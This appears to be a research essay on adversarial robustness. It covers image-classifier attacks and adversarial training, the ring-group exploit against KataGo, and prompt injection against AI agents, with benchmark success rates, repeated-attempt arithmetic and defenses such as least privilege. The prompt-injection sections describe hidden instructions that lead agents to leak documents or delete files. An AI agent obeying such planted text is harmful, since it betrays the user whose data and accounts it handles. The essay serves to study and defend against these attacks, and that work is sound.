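A harsher version of the experiment replaced the random class with a fixed one, so that, for example, all dogs were labelled "frog". A network that relied on visible shapes would then call every real dog a frog and score close to zero. The trained network scored 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% with random classes and 33.4% with fixed ones.

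This also explains why a picture altered to fool one network often fools others, since networks trained on similar pictures learn similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabeled pictures. Attacks made for the original network succeeded most often against the designs that learned most from those pictures.

Another of their experiments has held up less well. They built a training set containing mainly the patterns that an already robust network used, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the new network resisted changes of up to 3/255 fairly well, with a robust accuracy of 42.2%, but scored only 2.0% at 8/255. The robust network that had supplied the patterns scored 61.6%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) had taken a similar gap as a sign that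 robust patterns alone are not enough. Crawford and colleagues concluded instead that the new network had gone back to using fragile ones. Under either explanation, cleaning the data was not a substitute for changing the training method.

Some adversarial examples don't use patterns in the data. To find them, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting points. If an altered picture fooled the original network but hardly affected the other four, they counted it as a "bug", a blind spot of that one network. With changes of up to 1/255, about 64% of successful attacks on an ordinary network were bugs by their loosest criterion. At the usual limit of 8/255, the figure was 0.2%. Fragile patterns therefore explain nearly all successful attacks on ordinary networks in the standard test.

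If that is right, more pictures of the same kind won't solve the problem, because the fragile patterns will be in the new pictures too. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Ten times as much data reduced the success rate of attacks by only 3.2% on average, while a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. The attacks included random noise, masks and changes of style, and none used knowledge of the model's parameters, so they were weaker than those in the standard test.

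Ordinary training, rather than neural networks themselves, therefore looks like a structural barrier to robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a large enough network can represent almost any function, including one that resists attack. Ordinary training does not require the network to learn such a function.

### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training does ask for one. In place of the usual loss on each picture, it minimizes the loss on the worst version of the picture that an attacker could produce:

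minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, θ is the network's parameters, L is the loss, and δ is a change that moves no pixel value by more than 8/255. In the inner search, the training program searches for the maximum as an attacker would. It starts from a small random change, uses calculus to find whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss, and moves each value by 2/255 in that direction. It then pulls any value that has passed the limit back to it, and usually repeats the step ten times. The outer fit is an ordinary training step on the altered picture. The network's weak points shift as it changes, so the program has to search again at every training step.

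The search makes training take much more compute. An ordinary training step takes about as much compute as running the network three times. An adversarial step with ten rounds of search takes as much as running it 27 times, which is nine times as much as an ordinary step.

Defences against these changes work up to a point. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% in 2018 to 66% in late 2020 and 71% in 2023, according to RobustBench and *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023). *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported 73.71% for a network whose clean accuracy, its score on unaltered pictures, was 93.68%.

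Progress since then has been slow. In July 2026 the top entry on RobustBench was still a model from 2024, at 75.28%. The highest figure from 2026 is 76.4%, in Wang's *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Wang kept Bartoldson and colleagues' network frozen and changed only its final step, which now picks the class whose typical internal representation is closest to the picture's. In Wang's tests this raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. The figure is less reliable than a leaderboard score because the new step can switch abruptly between answers. This makes it harder to use calculus to find attacks, so a standard attack could fail even if the network were easy to fool. Wang therefore designed a test that attacks smoother substitutes for the model and tries the results on the real one.

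Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kinds of change it includes. When Zimmerli and colleagues trained networks further on attacked images, the networks became more resistant to changes in structure but not in color.

### The cost on ordinary pictures

A robust network makes more mistakes than a standard one when nobody is attacking it. Bunzel (2026) measured this in *VanillaBench* for all 186 robust models on RobustBench. CIFAR-100 has images the same size as CIFAR-10's but in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

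| Test | Robust models | Average points below the best ordinary model | Average points below an ordinary model of the same or similar design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the total change | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is a fairer measure of how much robustness reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models also have better designs. It is still approximate, because for about half the models Bunzel found no published score for an ordinary network of exactly the same design and used the score of a related one.

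On CIFAR-10, making a model robust now reduces its accuracy on unaltered images less than it once did. The most robust model classifies 93.6% of these images correctly, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model. But it still makes about 13 times as many mistakes, 6.4 per hundred images instead of 0.5. Few companies would accept that many more mistakes in a product that nobody is likely to attack.

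On Ilyas and colleagues' account, fragile patterns help to identify ordinary pictures, so a network that has learned to ignore them should be less accurate on those pictures. Ilyas and colleagues also described artificial cases in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, so this loss of accuracy isn't inevitable for every task. Some theorems prove a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but only under particular assumptions about the data.

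### The predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether scaling adversarial training would eventually solve CIFAR-10. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million pictures. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so they used image generators to make the rest. They also varied the quality of the generated pictures, which they measured with a score that equals zero when the generated pictures match the real ones statistically. They did more than 200 training runs in all.

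They then fitted the same kind of formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for language models, with one term for size, one for data and a floor. Their version raises the floor and changes the data term when the generated pictures are poor. For perfect pictures the result was

L(N, D) = 0.48 + 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of pictures. The exponents are smaller than those for Chinchilla, so scaling helps less. Halving the data term takes about 20 times as many pictures (2^(1/0.23)), and halving the size term takes about 18 times as many parameters. Halving both takes about 370 times the computation, compared with 91 times for Chinchilla.

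The formula implied that the previous record-holding network was too large for the number of pictures it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of that size on more pictures, with the same amount of computation, and it beat the old record by about a percentage point. Their 73.71% result came from a larger network trained on 500 million pictures.

To predict a ceiling, they converted loss (L) into accuracy with a straight line fitted to their own models: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L. At the loss floor of 0.48, this gives 89.8%, the ceiling "near 90%". Reaching it would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times as much computation as their record model took, which was a little over 10²¹ operations.

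The 90% ceiling is much less certain than the slow progress, because it assumes perfect generated pictures. With one of the best generators tested, the fitted floor on the loss was 0.56, which the same straight-line conversion from loss to accuracy turns into a ceiling of about 84%. Another formula put the floor for perfect pictures at 0.52, which gives 87%. The straight line also can't hold everywhere, since it would give an accuracy of 126% at a loss of zero, and the prediction extends it well beyond any of the trained models.

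Whether there is a ceiling also depends on the choice of formula. Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 models and fitted accuracy = C × (computation)^α, where C and α are constants. This formula has no ceiling and would eventually predict more than 100% accuracy, but the fit also shows robust accuracy rising very slowly with computation. Two different formulas fitted to different sets of models support that conclusion, so it deserves more confidence than any particular ceiling.

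Better methods could reduce the computation needed. If it fell tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's central estimate for AI capabilities in general, the gap would close in about nine years. But nothing suggests that adversarial training is improving that fast. The best robust accuracy has risen by less than three percentage points since early 2024.

### Pictures that no longer show their label

A ceiling below 100% could be a limit of neural networks or a fault in the test. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures on which the attack had fooled their best network. Three team members and GPT-4 labeled the attacked versions and rated their confidence. The three team members then labeled the originals.

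The people did about 25% worse on the attacked versions than on the originals. On average, they correctly labeled about 64% of the attacked pictures, while GPT-4 correctly labeled 44%. If they also correctly labeled the 7,371 pictures the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, almost exactly the ceiling the formula predicts.

In many cases the attack had changed what the picture showed. For example, one altered picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to the labelers. The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of its four labelers labeled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the pictures were invalid. In 39% of those, most labelers gave the same wrong answer as the network because the picture now seemed to show another class, while the rest showed nothing clear.

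The ceiling comes from the rule that defines the attack, which restricts how far pixel values may move but doesn't require the object to stay recognizable. If an attack makes a picture of a horse look like a dog, a classifier with perfect vision will answer "dog" and be marked wrong. To score 100%, it would have to name what the picture showed before the attack. This limit applies to every possible system, so it isn't evidence of a special weakness in neural networks.

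Removing the 727 invalid pictures makes the target reachable in principle, but it doesn't narrow the gap between people and the network. The network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and people's from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the difference is about 17 points with or without those pictures.

The close match between the two 90% figures may also be partly luck. The predicted ceiling could easily have been several points lower, and the human figure comes from three people who worked on the study. These three people also misclassified more than a tenth of the original pictures, which are small and blurry, so the attack doesn't account for all of their mistakes.

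### Whether the same pictures fool people

Most adversarial examples made against ordinary networks don't fool a person who has time to look. Bartoldson and colleagues review a 2018 experiment in which such pictures lowered people's accuracy only when people saw them briefly and had to answer quickly. Extra time may not help people with examples made against robust networks, which misled people more often than examples made against ordinary networks did in a 2023 experiment with larger photographs.

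The fragile-pattern account explains the difference. An attacker can fool an ordinary network by changing patterns that people don't use. A robust network relies less on these patterns, so the attacker has to change shapes and textures that people also use. As networks become more robust, successful attacks on them should fool people more often, so more of the test pictures will become invalid.

People may be easier to fool than these experiments suggest. In the standard test, the attacker knows every parameter of the network and can use calculus to search for its weak points, but nobody can do that with a human brain. The people in Bartoldson and colleagues' study saw pictures designed to fool a network. Their 90% score does not measure how well they would do on pictures designed to fool them.

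## Deliberate attacks on game-playing systems and language models

A system can be stronger than any person on average and still lose almost every time to an opponent who looks for its weak points. Suppose a system succeeds with probability sᵢ in situations of kind i, which make up a share qᵢ of ordinary use. Its average success is

q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + q₃s₃ + …

An attacker chooses the situation, so a system's performance under attack depends on the lowest success rate, sᵢ, among the situations the attacker can find and bring about. For example, a program might lose whenever one odd kind of position comes up, which happens in one game in 10,000, and win every other game. Its average is 99.99%, but an opponent who can steer every game into that kind of position will always win. Ordinary training does little to fix such a flaw, because fixing it would raise the average by only a hundredth of a percentage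 point.

### The programs that beat KataGo

KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go, learned mainly by playing against itself and is far stronger than the best human players. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using at most 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games when KataGo was set to play at a superhuman level. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move.

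Human amateurs could beat the attacker at Go, but it beat KataGo by getting it to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo rated the group as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. The strategy also worked against other leading Go programs. The programs probably misjudge these rings because they rarely build them when they train by playing against themselves.

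In 2024 Tom Tseng and several of the same researchers tested three defenses. For each one, they trained new attackers against the defended program.

| Defense | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Adding ring positions to KataGo's training games | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| Replacing KataGo's type of network with a transformer | 78% |

Some of the defenses worked well against attacks the researchers already knew, but none withstood the new attackers. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. The defended programs had apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning that rings in general can be captured.

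A Go program should be easy to defend, since the rules never change and the program starts out superhuman. But the attackers could play millions of games against an opponent that never adapted, which few attackers can do in real life. An unbeatable program is logically possible, because Go is finite and both players see the whole board, so a perfect strategy exists. In the experiments, self-play and more search were not enough to protect the program. The experiments did not settle whether many more rounds of training against attackers would be enough.

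### What happens when models, attacks and defenses grow

Howe and colleagues (2025) studied the same contest in language models by varying the model's size, the attacker's computation and the defender's computation. Without defensive training, larger models were not consistently harder to fool. Giving the attacker more computation steadily raised the attacks' success rate. Adversarial training lowered it, and larger models needed fewer examples to benefit. For any one model, though, extra computation helped the attacker more than the defender. The researchers thought defenders might still gain the advantage in the long run if they also kept making their models larger.

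Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used their data to ask how much computation a defender needs to bring the attack success rate down to 10%. Canale registered the method of analysis before looking at the results, which rules out choosing a method to suit them. On the main task, the computation needed grew in proportion to N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters. These models had all learned from the same amount of text, so the computation for their original training grew in proportion to N. Defense as a share of training therefore grew as

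N^0.60 / N = N^(−0.40)

The largest model had about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest, and defending it took about 33 times as much computation. That was 0.03% of the computation used to train it, compared with 0.3% for the smallest model. On this measure, robustness is an engineering hurdle that takes less computation, relative to training, as models grow.

However, the models were very small and the tasks very simple. The eight models ranged from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Chinchilla, a 2022 model, is 27 times as large as the biggest of them. The four tasks were detecting spam, judging whether a film review was positive, checking whether two passwords matched and comparing the lengths of two words. An attacker has far fewer ways to exploit a model that chooses between two labels than an assistant that can write anything, read websites and send emails.

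The exponent may also be too low. The smallest model went through 60 rounds of defensive training and the largest through only 5, and the attacks strengthened more slowly for the small models. Canale notes that this probably made the small models seem harder to defend than they are, which would exaggerate how quickly defense gets easier with size. The four smallest models went through the same procedure, but their results were too uncertain to settle the question. No model reached the 10% target when it was trained against a weaker kind of attack than the one used in the test.

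More importantly, the attacker's effort in the test was the same for every model, so the result shows what it takes to resist a fixed attack. But Howe and colleagues found that attackers who put in more effort succeed more often. Studies of larger models have also had mixed results. Of those Canale reviews, one found that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. Another found no link between size and resistance within model families of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

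### Why prompt injection may never go away

Prompt injection is a more practical problem for companies that use AI agents. An agent reads emails, websites and files to do a job for its user, and any of these can contain hidden instructions from somebody else. If the agent follows them, it might send private documents to a stranger or delete files.

The problem resembles SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A website that puts a visitor's text directly into a database command can end up running part of that text as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterized queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never runs the text. A language model instead receives its developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, and uses the whole sequence to predict the next token.

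The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made this argument in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, called language models "inherently confusable" and wrote that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. Developers can train models to prioritise the user's instructions, mark outside text as untrusted or try to detect attacks. But these methods are attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

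OpenAI also said that month that prompt injection, like scams on the web, was unlikely ever to be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

Both statements are about completely removing the risk from current designs. A future model might process trusted and untrusted text through separate channels, although it would still have to understand the untrusted text well enough to be useful.

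### Attack rates in 2026

Developers have made attacks much less likely to succeed. The best comparison between companies comes from a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with AI developers and the British and American government AI testing institutes. It follows a public competition, described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in which people tried to make agents obey hidden instructions. The benchmark has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they tended to work on several models.

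In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against the model 2.0% of the time, compared with 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company. Anthropic tested its own models without their extra safeguards and its rivals' models as the public uses them, so the comparison doesn't obviously favor Claude, though Anthropic was still reporting on its competitors.

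OpenAI's own tests of its models gave different results. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that hidden instructions succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94% against Luna, another version of GPT-5.6. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Luna did far worse than Sol, with attacks succeeding 43.9% of the time within 15 attempts. How often attacks on a model succeed evidently depends a great deal on who designs them.

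For this reason, rates from different tests don't form a trend. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards succeeded 8.0% of the time, while in the company's newer browser test, attacks on the later Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time. Comparisons within one test are more reliable. When both models reasoned before acting, the share of successful attempts fell between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from 7.03% to 0.56% in coding, from 7.14% to 0.54% in computer use and from 31.5% to 3.70% in a browser.

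As with KataGo, the general ability of language models was a poor guide to how well they resisted attacks. In the browser test, 29.7% of attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, compared with 0.93% against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. In the test of using a computer screen, Sonnet 5 was the more vulnerable of the two.

Newer models have since replaced these. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no rate. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1, also released in September, in the form its users get. A safety filter can pass some requests to the older Opus 4.8, which was much easier to attack, so the product's security depends partly on that model.

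### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If fifteen attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.969^15, or about 38%, almost twice the measured 20.0%. The formula overestimates the other models' rates too.

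| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts if independent | 15 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |

The attempts aren't independent because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks on a model work 14% of the time in 22% of scenarios and never work in the rest. A single attempt then succeeds 3.1% of the time on average (0.22 × 14%). After 15 attempts, the attacker has succeeded in about 90% of the vulnerable scenarios, or 20% of all scenarios. These invented figures reproduce both of Sol's results. In this example, further attempts would add little, since the total can't exceed 22%.

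Anthropic's test of computer use shows the same clustering directly. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Against Opus 5, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario. Successes spread at random would have reached about nine scenarios.

The formula overestimates attackers' success by more as the number of attempts grows. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. Even so, an attacker who made a hundred attempts was more likely than not to succeed. Against the next model, Opus 4.6, an attacker using a computer screen succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200, according to VentureBeat.

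Attackers can easily make many attempts, because one text on a public website can reach every agent that reads the page. At an average success rate of 0.2%, a million attempts would have an expected 2,000 successes, even if the attempts aren't independent. Even at a rate of one in a million, a million independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Attacks can also be harder to defend against because copies of a model share their mistakes, as driverless cars running the same software do. A text that fools one agent will probably fool many others doing similar work.

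Multiplying a benchmark's attack success rate by the number of attacks on the internet wouldn't reliably estimate how many succeed. The benchmark uses attacks that had already worked on other models, and most real attacks are probably weaker. Real attackers also don't know exactly how their target is set up, and repeated failures may expose them. But a fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, as happened with the defended versions of KataGo. In Anthropic's coding test, the attacking system had practiced on earlier models, so it hadn't adapted fully to Opus 5.

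None of the 1,290 browser attacks on Opus 5 succeeded with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, but the true success rate may not be zero. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three puts the rate for such attacks below about 0.23% with 95% confidence. Because successes tend to cluster within scenarios, it is safer to count the 129 scenarios, which means up to 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable.

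### Unsolvable but rare

The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader disputed the claim that general prevention is impossible, pointing out that the research Schneier linked to was about users who try to get around a model's rules. The reader added that a model with a different design might keep trusted and untrusted text apart.

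The two halves of Schneier's claim are compatible, because some attack may exist against every model even if very few attempts find one. Whether such a model is safe enough depends on the resources each attempt takes and the damage a successful attack does.

Payment card fraud is an encouraging comparison, because nobody has made it impossible, yet it takes only around 7 cents of every $100 spent by card. Banks limit the losses by blocking suspicious payments, capping amounts and reversing some payments afterward, and the police arrest some of the thieves. Prompt injection is harder to contain because nobody can take back a leaked document the way a bank can refund a stolen payment, and because attempts are very cheap. If an attempt costs a cent, a successful attack costs about 32 cents on average at Sol's single-attempt success rate of 3.1%, and $5 at Opus 5's rate of 0.2%. That is a large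 improvement for the defender, but it won't deter an attacker who expects to steal more than $5.

The defender can also reduce what a success is worth. The expected loss is

number of attempts × success rate × loss per success

Better training makes attacks less likely to succeed, and limits on what an agent may do reduce the loss when one does. Suppose an agent pays invoices and faces a million attacks, 0.2% of which succeed. If the payment software requires a person to approve anything over $50, the attackers can steal at most $100,000. With a limit of $5,000, they could steal up to $10 million. The limit works however an attacker words the hidden text, because ordinary software, not the language model, enforces it.

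David C recommends this kind of protection over filtering out malicious text. One rule is that an agent should have no more authority than the person whose text it is reading. An agent reading a stranger's email could then summarize it but couldn't open the user's private files. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities led by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists ten principles for managing AI agents. The first is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs.

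Such limits make agents less useful. The Record reports that the person who proposed the rule about strangers' text acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Many people want an agent so that it can read messages from strangers and act on them, for example by booking a meeting or paying a bill. The risk may be structurally impossible to eliminate in models that take in instructions and outside text as a single sequence, but lowering the rate of successful attacks has so far been an engineering problem. David C advises that a job may not be a good use for a language model if even a rare successful attack would be intolerable.

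## What has been proved impossible, and under what assumptions

Nobody has proved that prompt injection is impossible to eliminate. Some other limits do have proofs, though each proof depends on its assumptions.

Proofs also differ in how much they rule out. Some show only that the error rate can't reach zero, though it might still get low enough for the job. Others show that the error rate must stay too high for the system to be useful. Among the theorems that people cite against neural networks, those of the second kind depend on assumptions that real data probably don't meet.

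### Accuracy against robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that for some data no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. They invented a simple example in which each item has a label, +1 or −1, and one strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time. Each item also has d weak features, which are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η times the label. If d is 10,000 and η is 3/√d, or 0.03, each weak feature is almost useless alone.

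Together, the weak features predict the label better than the strong one does. Averaging them shrinks the standard deviation to 0.01, so the average is typically three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign gives the right label about 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can put the average three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero. A classifier that relies on the average is then right only about 0.1% of the time. A shift of 0.06 is too small to change the sign of the strong feature, which is either 1 or −1.

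If the strong feature is right with probability p, any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ × p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered items can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

The proof compares two groups of items that look identical, with the strong feature pointing to +1 and the weak features to −1. The first group consists of unaltered items labeled −1 whose strong feature is wrong. The second consists of items labeled +1 whose weak features the attacker has reversed. A classifier can't tell the groups apart, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The second group is 19 times as common under attack as the first is without one (95% against 5%), so a small gain in ordinary accuracy causes a large loss of robust accuracy.

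Even in this invented world, a classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without an attack, so the theorem rules out only perfection. It also assumes that no feature is both fully reliable and hard to attack. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found reasons to doubt this for real pictures. Any two CIFAR-10 training pictures from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the usual attacker may change each value by only 0.031. They proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each picture the label of the nearest class is perfectly accurate and stays correct under any change of up to r. They therefore blamed training methods for the accuracy that robust networks lose.

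Yang and colleagues' proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not how to learn it. The classifier measures the distance to every possible picture in a class, and a learner has only a sample. Pixel distance may also exaggerate how far apart the classes are. Bartoldson and colleagues found that permitted changes made some pictures look like another class to people, even though those pictures were still far from any training picture of that class by Yang and colleagues' measurements.

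### Why errors can be close to everything

Other theorems come from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. On an ordinary sphere with a radius of 1, the points within 0.1 of the northern half cover 55% of the surface. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture, they cover all but about one part in 70 million. The points within 0.1 of any other region that fills half of the sphere cover at least as much, by a result called an isoperimetric inequality.

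Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used this kind of geometry to show that, for one artificial dataset, even a small error rate puts the average point close to an error, whatever the model. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a more general version. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere. A random item from that class is misclassified, or lies within a distance ε of a point with a different label, with a probability of at least

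1 − V × √(π/8) × e^(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

Here n is the number of dimensions, and V is the highest density of the class, relative to an even spread over the sphere. In the proof, points with other labels fill at least half of the sphere, so almost every point is close to one of them. The remaining points are safe, but they occupy a tiny area, and V limits how much of the class can lie there.

Pixel values fill a cube rather than a sphere, and the corresponding bound for straight-line distance in a cube is

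1 − U × e^(−2πε²)/(2πε)

where U is the highest density of the class compared with an even spread over the cube. The standard attack on CIFAR-10 can move a picture by at most √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. For changes of that size, the bound guarantees nothing once U exceeds about 2 billion. That sounds extreme, but density rises quickly in 3,072 dimensions. If a class avoids just 1% of each pixel value's range and fills the rest evenly, its density is 1/0.99^3072, or about 26 trillion. Real pictures are far more restricted, because neighboring pixels are usually similar.

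The theorem would rule out a classifier that is useful under attack if real classes were spread out enough, since nearly every picture would then be close to an error. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if the pictures of at least one class are concentrated in an exponentially small part of the space. People seem to recognize pictures robustly, so natural pictures are probably concentrated in this way. Pal and colleagues also proved that a robust classifier must exist if each class is concentrated in its own region, well separated from the others.

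Shafahi and colleagues called the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how changes to an input are measured. They noted that a classifier could escape their bounds by answering "don't know" to most unfamiliar inputs. An attacker could then alter ordinary pictures so that the classifier answers "don't know" to them, which would make it less useful even though it wouldn't mislabel them.

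### The data and parameters that robustness needs

Even when a robust classifier exists, it may take much more data to learn. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes that form round clouds in d dimensions, with centers at opposite points. They set the noise so that one labeled example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. To resist changes of up to ε in every coordinate, a classifier needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as

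ε²√d / log d

This holds for every learning method, however much computation it uses. A learner that has seen only a few examples can estimate the two centers only roughly. The attacker shifts each new item toward zero by the learner's best estimate of its class's center. Based on those examples, the shifted items are equally likely to come from either class, so the learner can only guess. With more examples, the estimated centers move away from zero, until canceling them would take a larger shift than the attacker is allowed.

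The theorem therefore sets a minimum number of training examples for robustness, below which the classifier is useless under attack. That number also depends on the kind of data. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, every input value is either −1 or +1, like a black or white pixel. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two undoes the attack, so one example is enough again. A similar step greatly reduced the data needed for robustness on handwritten digits, which are almost black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

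The requirement for extra data in the cloud model also applies only to labeled examples. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows that unlabeled examples can make up the difference, and *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that a single labeled example is enough, given enough unlabeled ones. Unlabeled pictures are usually much cheaper to collect.

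Robustness may also need larger networks. A robust model has to be smooth, meaning that its output changes little when its input changes a little. The Lipschitz constant, L, is the most that the output can change per unit of distance. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions so closely that it fits some of the noise. They proved that L must then be at least of the order of

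√(nd/p)

About n parameters are normally enough to fit n examples, but the model's Lipschitz constant L, which limits how sharply its output can change with its input, is then at least of the order of √d, where d is the dimension of the data. Keeping L constant as d grows takes about n × d parameters.

In many dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same output for almost all inputs. If the function is chosen before the labels are seen, the chance that it fits n random labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so for one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting, p has to be at least about nd/L², which rearranges into the formula.

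The step about nearly constant output depends on an assumption about the inputs, and nobody knows how well photographs meet it. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption and proves a weaker bound of √(n/p), so about n parameters may be enough for some data. Bubeck and Sellke note that developers could avoid the bound by stopping training before the model fits the noise.

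Bubeck and Sellke applied their law to ImageNet, which has 14 million pictures of about 200,000 numbers each. They assumed an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude lower, because the pictures vary in far fewer than 200,000 independent ways. This gave a minimum of 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks that researchers had trained to be robust on ImageNet had 0.1 to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke called the exercise highly speculative, and the result depends heavily on the assumed dimension. Another estimate they cite puts it at about 40, which would require only 560 million parameters, a size that some of those networks had already reached. Even if the higher estimate is right, the law sets an engineering requirement that developers can meet by adding parameters.

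### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, shows that every learning method does only as well as guessing on inputs it hasn't seen, when results are averaged over every possible way of labeling the inputs. Suppose there are eight possible inputs, each labeled 0 or 1, and a learner sees six of the labels. The other two inputs could have the labels 00, 01, 10 or 11, and all four possibilities fit what the learner has seen. Whatever it predicts, it gets one of the two right on average across those four possibilities.

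The no-free-lunch theorem would rule out useful classifiers if every labeling were equally likely. Two nearly identical photographs would then be no more likely to share a label than a photograph of a cat and one of a truck. Real labels follow patterns, which is why classifiers can label unseen pictures correctly. The theorem implies that every successful learner, including a person, needs a built-in preference for certain patterns. It does not establish whether neural networks have the right preferences for a given task.

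### Facts that appear only once

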